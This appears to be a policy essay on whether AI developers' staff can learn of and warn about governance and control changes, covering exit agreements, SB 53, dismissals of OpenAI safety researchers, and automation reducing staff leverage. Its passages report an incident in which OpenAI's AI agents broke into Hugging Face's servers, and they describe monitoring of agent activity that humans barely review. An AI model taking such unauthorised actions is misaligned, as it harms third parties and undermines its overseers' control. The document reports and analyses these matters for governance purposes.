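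Some failures must also be missing from the public record, particularly at companies whose former employees have promised not to criticise them. The cases in which staff had the most influence are missing too. For example, a founder might drop a planned sale because her senior researchers privately object, leaving no sale to report.

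## Why informed staff may stay silent or lack the power to act

An employee who learns that a buyer is taking over her company may see a danger and still say nothing. A contract may forbid her to criticise the company, her stock may lose value if she speaks, or she may expect to lose her job. Even if she speaks, managers can ignore her once AI systems can do her work. Telling staff more about governance and control decisions does not remove any of these obstacles.

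### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Kelsey Piper described the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), an article for the news site Vox. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity (stock they had already earned). Equity made up much of OpenAI's pay, so the company was in effect threatening to take back wages.

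Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Blocking sales was also a serious threat, because employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

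OpenAI may well never have used the clause, but that is little evidence of how well it worked, since a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that already keeps everyone quiet. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed and then held back something they would otherwise have said.

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one had previously worked there. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked developers for four commitments and have got some of what they wanted.

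| What the letter asked for | What has changed since |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks, and no use of equity to punish it | OpenAI had just dropped its clause. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce past agreements against former staff who raised safety concerns |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but not one that reaches an outside expert body |
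| Freedom to discuss risks in public while protecting trade secrets | Each company still sets its own rules |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No general legal protection appears to exist |

A month later, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate other terms in OpenAI's agreements. They said the company had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to give up any government reward for doing so. Since 2011, an SEC rule has forbidden companies to obstruct reports to the commission, but an employee who doesn't know about the rule may obey an unlawful contract.

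Ending a ban on criticism also leaves the ordinary duty of confidentiality in place. A former researcher can now publicly call OpenAI's directors weak, but she still can't reveal that they were negotiating a merger if she learned it at work. The letter would not clearly have helped her either, because its signatories sought protection for raising concerns about risk, and a company could argue that a merger or a new share class is not a risk in itself.

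### Stock and silence

Owning company stock can discourage staff from raising concerns, even if the stock's terms don't mention criticism. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied several hundred American companies accused of misstating their finances. While misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower allegation.

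Stock options can give employees a stronger financial reason to stay silent than shares do. Suppose an engineer has options to buy 100,000 shares at $50 each, and the shares trade at $60. She could make $1 million by exercising them. If she reveals something that cuts the share price by 10%, to $54, her gain would fall by $600,000, to $400,000. A colleague who owns $1 million of ordinary shares would lose $100,000 from the same fall, a sixth as much. An employee whose options have not yet vested may lose all of them if the company dismisses her.

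The study can't prove that managers granted options to keep employees quiet. A company with an inflated share price might favour options simply because they look generous and cost no cash. But options can discourage employees from speaking up even if managers didn't intend that.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than the media or industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). That share is still low, given how hard it is to run a fraud at a large company without some employee noticing.

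In 82% of the cases where the employee who revealed a fraud was named, that employee reported being dismissed, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to speak up. Under a federal law against defrauding the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The law matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others.

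This evidence concerns fraud. A lawful sale to a careless buyer produces no fine or recovered money to fund a reward. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth over $1 million. Staff could qualify if their company lied to investors about who controlled it, but not if it told investors the truth about a bad owner.

Owning stock can give staff a reason to object to a deal, as it did for Windsurf's employees when Google hired their leaders without buying their shares. But staff are most likely to keep quiet about a deal that is dangerous for the public and lucrative for them. A developer could reduce this problem by paying more in cash, or by letting staff sell some of their stock regularly, so that less of their wealth depends on the next deal.

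### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In late September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into its most serious incident of the summer, in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

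Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said the company told him in person that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

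Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had read an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information for an article about a new model design that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their own work.

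OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers after "a thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A research leader's memo to staff said the company strongly agreed with the three researchers'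 recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. OpenAI therefore had recent reasons to worry about leaks. The researchers say they never gave its confidential information to anyone outside the company. Because the messages disappeared, it is harder for either side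 to prove its account.

OpenAI has not publicly said what information it believes each researcher shared, with whom, or which rule this broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three researchers also mention a rumour that someone shared a "board-level memo", which they say the company never raised with them. The case would bear directly on governance decisions if they had passed on a memo about who should run OpenAI, but no public source describes the memo's contents or confirms that anyone shared it.

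Both sides could be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies on working with outsiders while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. A company could honestly believe that an employee had broken a rule while she just as honestly believed that she had followed her team's practice.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

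### How fear affects those who remain

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees have to guess what they can safely do. Wang said the message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The three researchers warn of a chilling effect, but no one seems to have measured it.

Even a modest effect of fear would matter, and it would reduce the chance of a collective objection proportionally more than the chance of a single warning. In the earlier invented example, each informed employee has a 2% chance of raising a problem. If fear halves that, the chance of at least one warning among 100 such employees falls from 87% to 63%, and the chance of at least five falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

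OpenAI could reply that strict enforcement also deters leaks. If it halves each person's chance of leaking from 0.2% to 0.1%, the chance of a leak among the hundred falls from 18% to about 10%. That is valuable, particularly before a merger. The company could get much of this benefit with fewer drawbacks by telling staff exactly what they may discuss and with whom, because people who don't know the limits will avoid even discussions that are allowed. The three researchers asked for such rules in their letter. OpenAI could also give dismissed employees its reasons in writing, and let directors who were not involved check the evidence without publishing it.

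Raising a concern internally has not always felt safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo warning that the company needed better protection against espionage, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that he said he received an official warning from HR for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for allegedly leaking information, and said his security concerns were not the reason. The two cases are too few and too disputed to establish that OpenAI punishes people for speaking to directors, but they show why an employee might fear it.

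Some staff have spoken out. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. But signing a public petition does not require anyone to reveal a secret or act alone, whereas warning about an unannounced merger means doing both.

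Staff who do speak up may be unable to change a decision. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*. These employees had the information, understood the risk and raised it internally, but lacked the authority to change the decision.

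### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written to protect whistleblowers at AI developers. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

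The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. They probably cover an employee who tests models for dangerous abilities, but not a lawyer or accountant working on a merger, who is much more likely to know about the deal.

Protected employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the same kind of safety job and the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

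- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with making biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control.
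- The developer has broken the safety and transparency rules in the same law.

A developer may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors and officers at least quarterly.

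Suppose the founder in the hypothetical sale runs a large frontier developer in California, and one of its safety researchers goes to the attorney general.

| What the researcher reports | Would SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|
| The founder is selling control of the company | No. The sale is lawful and is not itself a catastrophic risk |
| The buyer plans to remove the safety team's power to delay releases | Doubtful, unless she can connect the change to a specific and substantial danger |
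| The buyer plans to release a model that helps make biological weapons, without the safeguards that prevent this | Probably |
| Since the sale, the company has released a model without a review that its published safety framework requires | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe it |

The last case is an improvement on the law before 2026, when a developer could break its own safety policy without breaking the law. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But if a new owner changes the framework, and the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, the researcher would have no violation to report.

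Older California law covers more people. Any employee can report a suspected violation of state or federal law to the government, or to someone at the company who has authority over them or is authorized to investigate. An accountant could rely on this law if she thought the founder was deceiving shareholders about the sale, but not if she only thought the buyer was reckless.

Neither law would clearly have helped the three OpenAI researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that California law protects reports made to the government or within the company, but not those made to private outsiders or the press. Nolan, who quotes him, concludes that the researchers probably would not qualify as whistleblowers, based on what is known. Bullock also thinks that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection, although he reserved judgement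 on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss anyone. A practical argument for his position is that a company can't easily tell a responsible outside expert from one who will pass its secrets to a rival.

SB 53 remains in force. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, refers to the law's safety frameworks as a current requirement. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill offering broader protection, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors across the country who report violations of federal law involving AI, security failures that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, Congress or their own managers.

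Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. Even if it did, an employee reporting only a change of control would still need to point to a broken law, a security failure or a specific danger. A legislature that wanted to protect such reports would have to name changes of control in the law. It could protect only confidential reports to a public official, so that the law would not let staff publish merger plans.

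### When the company needs fewer people

OpenAI's staff were able to bring Altman back in 2023 because the company could not operate without them. AI companies may not always depend on staff this much. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the transfer of all AI research and development to AI agents inside the company, including decisions about safety and release. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and find that companies have gone furthest in handing off the first two.

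Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. AI agents led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. An agent leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. In over 90% of the work, agents either led or did large parts under close human direction. Subtracting the 26% they led leaves roughly two-thirds of the work under close human direction.

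People see less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. This affects what employees know as well as how much they matter. An engineer who wrote a piece of software herself might notice that it reserved special access for the chief executive, but she is less likely to notice if one agent wrote it and another checked it.

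Decisions have shifted to AI agents the least. People still choose the broad direction of research and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues see early signs of change, including an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. They report that companies expect the handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028, after which agents would develop their successors without human direction, work, review or approval.

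Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, which suggests that staff still have considerable leverage for now. If those people walked out, much of the agents' work would soon stop, even though the agents write nearly all the code. Staff leverage depends less on how much of the work people do than on whether the rest can continue without them. This waiting also gives the company a strong reason to remove people from the process.

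The 2023 revolt at OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much automation it would take to defeat a walkout. All but 23 of the company's 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave, and those 23 were too few to run it. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If an agent workday produced as much as a human one, 23 people using agents at that ratio could do the work of about 154, or 20% of the original workforce. To do the work of all 770, they would need about 32 agent workdays for each of their own.

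This calculation is crude, because an agent's day may be worth much more or much less than a person's, and some tasks may need a particular person. It also assumes the company cannot run more agents when people leave, though it probably could if it had the computing power. Still, an owner could withstand a mass resignation before automating every job, as long as she had enough loyal staff to direct the agents.

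Before the handoff is complete, power may therefore shift to a few employees. If only 30 people can approve training runs and releases, ten of them refusing could matter more than a letter from 700 others. But these 30 are likely to be senior, well paid and close to the chief executive, who may have chosen them for their loyalty. A staff panel elected by the whole workforce might know about a dangerous change of owner but lack the support of anyone whose departure would hurt the company.

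People will formally keep governance decisions for longer. Delaware law requires every director to be human, so an AI agent cannot sit on the board of Anthropic, OpenAI or Alphabet. Directors could still rely on agents for nearly everything they know about the company. With fewer employees to consult, they would find it harder to check whether the agents or the chief executive had told them the truth. The kind of power seizure that Davidson and colleagues fear would also be easier to hide.

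Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the important decisions that only people may make, such as approving large training runs and shutting down agents. They would also have companies plant flawed proposals to test whether the people responsible for approvals exercise judgement. These measures would keep some people in positions where they could refuse, but would not by themselves ensure that those people learn about a merger or protect them from dismissal.

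Staff who want the right to be notified of decisions, given reasons for them or heard on them have a better chance of getting it while the company still depends on their work. They would also need that right written into a charter, a contract or a law, because a chief executive who granted it informally to keep researchers from leaving could withdraw it once they were easy to replace.

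## What secrecy protects and what it costs

A written right to be told about governance and control decisions would need exceptions, because some decisions go wrong if staff hear of them too early. Each exception should allow only the secrecy needed to prevent the harm that justifies it. A company can hide the content of a decision or the fact that it is making one, and it can do either temporarily or permanently. For example, a board that announces a review of the chief executive's position and promises a report in a month is temporarily hiding only the content. If a board pays off a departing director and never mentions their dispute, it permanently hides that there was a dispute.

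### A deal that leaks before signing

If talks to sell a company leak to the press, the buyer may worry about losing customers or researchers, or suspect the seller of leaking to raise the price. Alperovych, Cumming and colleagues (2021), in *M&A Rumors about Unlisted Firms*, examined 68,044 attempted purchases of private companies in 88 countries. Buyers completed 76% of the deals that stayed quiet and 35% of those that leaked. Leaks don't explain the whole gap, since a quarrel inside the company can both cause a leak and make the deal fail. After adjusting for such other causes, Alperovych and colleagues estimated that a leak lowers the chance of completion by about 26 percentage points. Leaked deals that closed had prices 16% higher relative to sales, but the higher prices did not make up for the deals that failed.

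The 26-point figure is probably too high. The study counted a deal as leaked if the media mentioned it more than three days before the official announcement, or if no announcement ever came. Any deal in the data that collapsed before it was announced therefore counted as leaked, and talks that collapsed in secret could not be included.

For listed companies the harm looks smaller. *The Leak Effect* (2026), a webinar run by SS&C Intralinks, which sells software for deals, featured researchers from Bayes Business School in London discussing takeovers announced in 2024. They treated a deal as leaked if the target's share price moved abnormally in the month before the announcement, which happened in 10% of cases. Buyers completed 78% of the leaked deals, against 83% of all deals, and leaked deals took about two weeks longer. These figures probably understate the harm, because they leave out any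 deal that a leak ended before it was announced. It also isn't settled whether leaks lower completion rates. *Leaked information on M&A deals leads to higher valuations*, published by the same school under its former name, Cass Business School, found that the completion rate for leaked deals in 2014–2016 was almost five percentage points higher than for others.

The hypothetical founder with 2,000 employees can use both estimates to work out what she would lose by telling staff before she signs. The table uses the same invented 0.2% chance that any one informed person leaks.

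| People told | Chance of a leak | Fall in the chance of completion, if a leak costs 5 points | Fall, if a leak costs 26 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2% | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 18% | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| 2,000 | 98% | 4.9 points | 25.5 points |

Even on the higher estimate, telling a staff panel of 11 adds almost no risk to the deal, while telling everyone could reduce her chance of closing by a quarter. The risk of a leak is therefore a good reason to keep most staff out of the talks, but not to exclude everyone. A leak is also much less of a threat once both sides have signed, because the buyer can no longer simply walk away.

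It is less clear how often staff leak. The Bayes researchers said that leaks are almost always deliberate and that employees and managers are the most likely source, but they offered little evidence beyond a poll. Alperovych and colleagues found that buyers were the most frequent source of the leaks they could trace, and target companies the least frequent. The fear that a leak will attract rival bidders also has little support. In 2023, rivals appeared in 4.7% of leaked deals and 5.2% of deals that did not leak, according to SS&C Intralinks' *2024 M&A Deal Leaks Report* (2024).

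A company can sometimes disclose that it is considering a deal and withhold only the terms, as SpaceX and Tesla did when they formed their special committees. This works less well when the buyer insists on secrecy or when researchers would leave for rivals if they heard the news. A leak that sinks a deal does the public some good if the buyer was reckless, but leaks also sink deals with careful buyers.

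### A board investigating its chief executive

A chief executive who learns of an investigation can delete messages, pressure witnesses or rally staff and investors before the directors have established the facts. OpenAI's directors feared something like this in 2023. In such a case the existence of the investigation is the sensitive information, so even a notice to staff that the board is "looking into a senior executive" would alert the executive.

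The board has a strong need for silence, but only until it has copied the records and interviewed the main witnesses, or has suspended the executive. This should take weeks. Once the board has dismissed the executive, it can usually describe the conduct without saying who reported it.

Deciding what to tell staff is harder when an investigation clears the executive. If the accusation was false and few people knew of it, an announcement would harm an innocent person and give staff no information they need. If half the company already knew, silence would look like a cover-up, and the board would do better to say that it had investigated and what it had concluded. In both cases, a friendly board might clear its chief executive too easily. Staff can't detect this if they never learn of the investigation, so the case for permanent silence depends on whether someone independent of the executive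 has seen the evidence.

### Frank debate among directors

Directors may say less, or speak more carefully, if they expect other people to read their words. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and most members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept transcripts all along. He had warned that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", but the Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts five years after each meeting and later extended the policy to new meetings.

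Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, treated this surprise as a natural experiment. They compared what the 19 people who were members at the time said in the four years before the change with what they said in the four years after. They used software to count the members' words, questions and figures, and to sort their remarks by topic. Because the economy also changed over those years, the main test compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have more need to build a reputation, so a future audience should affect them more.

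The committee discusses policy in two rounds, and the change affected them differently. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. After the change, newer members quoted more figures and raised a wider range of topics in this round. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, their use of figures rose by about half of the earlier average. Hansen and colleagues call this effect discipline, meaning that people prepare more when they expect an audience.

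In the second round, members respond to the chairman's proposal, largely without prepared remarks. Here the newer members showed the opposite effect, conformity. Relative to the veterans, their questions fell by about half of the earlier average and their statements by a third. They also kept to fewer topics and became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. The committee as a whole asked 29% fewer questions in this round and used 30% more words, so members were making longer speeches and conversing less.

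To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later discussed the topics that one member had raised. By this measure, newer members gained influence after 1993, including over Greenspan, which suggests that the extra preparation outweighed the lost candour. But members can take up a topic that isn't the right one to discuss, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

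Publicity may also move disagreements out of formal meetings. The economist Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed members now settle embarrassing disagreements before they meet. His figures imply that governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, and only four in the following 20 years. Publishing the transcripts may not be the only cause, since Greenspan may also have become more dominant in the 1990s. Private talks do not seem to explain the findings of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when the researchers excluded the governors, the members who met the chairman privately.

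For an AI developer, this evidence supports keeping secret who said what in a board meeting, but not the decision or the reasons for it, because Hansen and colleagues studied the publication of members' own words. A longer delay before publication would not fully solve the problem, since members changed their behaviour even when publication was five years away. It would be better to publish only part of the record. In 2015 the Bank of England committed to publishing, after eight years, transcripts of the second day of its interest-rate meetings, when members read out prepared explanations. It does not publish transcripts of the first day, when they argue freely. A developer's board could likewise give staff a written explanation of a merger and keep the preceding argument private.

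People do not always speak candidly in private meetings either. The newer Fed members grew reluctant to contradict their chairman, who was in the room with them. Company directors often meet with the chief executive present too, and keeping the minutes from staff does not make it easier for them to disagree with the chief executive.

### Individuals' privacy and legal position

A director might resign because she is ill, or an executive might leave after a colleague complains of harassment. Disclosing these reasons could hurt the director or the complainant for the rest of their careers, and that risk does not end when the company signs a contract or appoints a successor. This is the clearest case for permanent secrecy, but it applies only to the personal details, not to the fact that someone left.

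When a company withholds the reason for a director's departure, it usually cites "personal reasons". This tells staff little, because companies also use the phrase to cover disputes. The company can tell staff more by also ruling out specific causes, for example by saying that the director had no disagreement with the board over safety. It can say this only if it is true, and the director should be free to contradict it.

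Legal risk deserves more suspicion as a reason for secrecy. A board that publishes an accusation it can't prove may face a defamation claim, so it has good reason to wait for an inquiry and publish only what the evidence supports. Under American law, a company can also lose the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice by circulating it to employees who don't need it, but it can still explain its decision in its own words without sharing that advice. A secrecy clause in a severance agreement is a weaker excuse, since the company chose to sign it.

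### Rivals and states

Besides news about directors and share classes, board papers often contain information that would help a rival. A merger proposal may describe an unreleased system or next year's chip orders, and a rival that learns early of a chief executive's departure can start recruiting his team. The company can remove the technical passages from what it tells staff, and the rival loses its recruiting advantage once everyone hears about the departure.

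Some governance arrangements are security measures. Suppose two of five designated people must approve any copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Publishing their names would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to bribe or threaten. Staff can know the rule, and who appoints the five, without knowing the names. The names can reasonably stay secret for as long as the arrangement lasts.

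The risk of espionage, like the risk of leaks, depends on how many people are told. If a state has one informant among 2,000 employees, anything the company tells all of them reaches that state. A panel of 11 employees drawn at random would have about a 1 in 180 chance of including the informant. An elected panel would be riskier, because the informant could run for a seat.

### The costs of silence

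Staff who are told nothing about a merger still talk about it, which can harm both them and the company. *Communication with Employees Following a Merger* (Schweiger and DeNisi, 1991) describes a field experiment that tested this at an organisation that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received limited information, while those at another received a "realistic merger preview", a programme that told them regularly and frankly what to expect through a newsletter, a telephone hotline and meetings with managers. The researchers measured outcomes such as stress, job satisfaction, commitment and trust in the company four times.

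The preview reduced the damage, and the benefit lasted until the study ended. Some measures returned to roughly their pre-announcement levels. *Benefits of internal communication* (Kippenberger, 1998) describes what appears to be the same merger, between two large light manufacturers that planned to cut redundant staff and facilities. If it is the same merger, the frank information helped even though some of it was bad news.

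The experiment compared only two plants, so it had in effect one case of each kind, however many employees answered the questions. A better manager or fewer threatened jobs at the preview plant could have produced part of the difference. Measuring the same plants repeatedly guards against differences that existed at the start, but not against those that arose later. The preview gave staff attention as well as facts, and either could have helped. It began after the deal was announced, so the experiment did not test the effect of telling staff while a deal is still secret.

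Later research has mostly had similar results. *The impact of change process and context on change reactions and turnover* followed employees through a merger and found that those who attended more information sessions were less anxious, though calmer people may simply have attended more sessions. In *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004) surveyed pilots three times while another airline took over theirs, and found that communication helped reduce their uncertainty. La Beur's (2001) master's thesis, *Communications effect on employee anxiety and loyalty during a merger*, is an exception. It had 119 people read invented merger announcements, and neither the source of the news nor its level of detail had the expected effect, but the participants' own jobs were not at risk.

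What a company tells its staff seems to matter as much as how often it talks to them. A University of Kentucky summary of research by Labianca and Sung advises managers to meet each employee to discuss what will happen to their job, rather than rely on videos and town halls about the benefits of a merger. Without such talks, employees rely on rumour, imagine the worst and sometimes leave. For a safety researcher, the equivalent question is probably whether her team will keep its power to delay a release, and a speech about the mission does not answer that.

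Staff who find out that managers hid a sale have reason to doubt what managers tell them later, even when it is true. This worsens the distrust that Freeman and Lazear modelled. Early disclosure can also reduce trust if the plan then fails, as DeepMind's plan for independence did.

These studies measured how employees felt, but none measured the errors that go uncorrected because of secrecy. For example, if the founder's lawyers overlook the board resolution that gives the safety team its power, the people who kept the sale secret may never find out.

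Staff may also act quickly on a wrong story, as the competing explanations at OpenAI in 2023 showed. A company that plans to say nothing should expect leaks to create this risk fairly often. By the Alperovych study's broad definition, about a quarter of its private deals leaked, and the Bayes figures put the share at 16% for listed technology, media and telecoms deals. A developer negotiating a sale therefore needs an explanation ready for its staff well before it hopes to announce the sale.

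### When to wait and when never to tell

Investigations and unsigned deals justify a delay in telling staff, and often justify not disclosing that they exist. Both reasons for secrecy end with an event the company can name in advance, such as a signature or a suspension. Naming that event matters because directors who intend to speak "when the time is right" can find a reason every month to wait longer.

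A company can permanently keep secret a director's illness, a witness's name, and who argued for what in the boardroom. It can also withhold technical or security information for as long as it is dangerous. It can protect all of this and still tell its staff that it has a new owner or chief executive, and give the main reasons for the change. If the real reason is itself private, the company can say so and state what the reason was not.

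It is least clear whether staff should be told about deals that fail. Nothing visible has changed, so permanent silence is easy, and the company may fear that researchers will leave if they learn it was for sale. The buyer may also come back. These are good reasons to wait, perhaps for a year, and to withhold the buyer's name, but they are weaker reasons never to tell staff. A founder who has tried to sell control once may try again, and staff who knew about the first attempt could ask beforehand what would happen to the safety team if she succeeded.

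## Disclosure rules a developer could adopt

Limits on secrecy only work if a developer has written rules about what it must disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, and the first two promise their staff some information about dangerous models. None of the three companies promises in its framework to tell staff about a new director, a merger or a new share class.

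### What developers promise now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises staff the most information. Every three to six months, the company publishes a redacted report on the risks of its models. It promises to share the full report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. These employees can object if the public version leaves out too much for an outsider to judge the risk. All full-time employees also receive the company's plan for improving its safety measures.

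Under the same policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do about the risks. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Staff will therefore learn promptly of changes to the safety rules, but the policy does not entitle them to be told when the people who can change those rules are replaced.

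Anthropic employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, and since February 2026 they can also ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that this reporting system does not cover other misconduct. A complaint about a reckless buyer would be covered only if the buyer's plans broke the policy.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, any employee can get a summary of a model's test results and of the safety advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details, but they have to ask for it. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising this document, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet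 Californian and EU law, commits the company to publishing material changes to that framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days, but does not promise that staff will be told sooner.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains no commitment to inform staff. Its one-paragraph governance section refers to clearly defined responsibilities but does not name who holds them. Google would aim to tell government authorities if a model posed a serious risk to public safety that the company had not reduced.

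Anthropic's practice shows that a developer can trust hundreds of employees with sensitive information. A developer could tell a similar group about governance and control decisions, but the temptation to leak is different because news of a merger, for example, can lose its value to a leaker in weeks.

### A map of who holds which power

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish a governance map listing who can stop a large training run, the release of a powerful model, or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. For each power, the map would also show who can override the holder and which body must be told about an override. A developer could publish this map without waiting for rivals or a new law.

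Their map covers decisions about models, but a developer could extend it to the board and the owners. For the listed company in the earlier hypothetical, whose founder casts 52.6% of the votes, part of the map might look like this:

| Power | Holder | Who can override or remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Head of safety, under a board resolution | The board, by repealing the resolution |
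| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | The founder, by replacing directors |
| Elect the board | The founder | Nobody, unless she sells her shares |

The head of safety could see from this table that her power to delay a release ultimately depends on the founder. When the founder looks for a buyer, the safety team and the lawyers drafting the contract would already know what to ask about.

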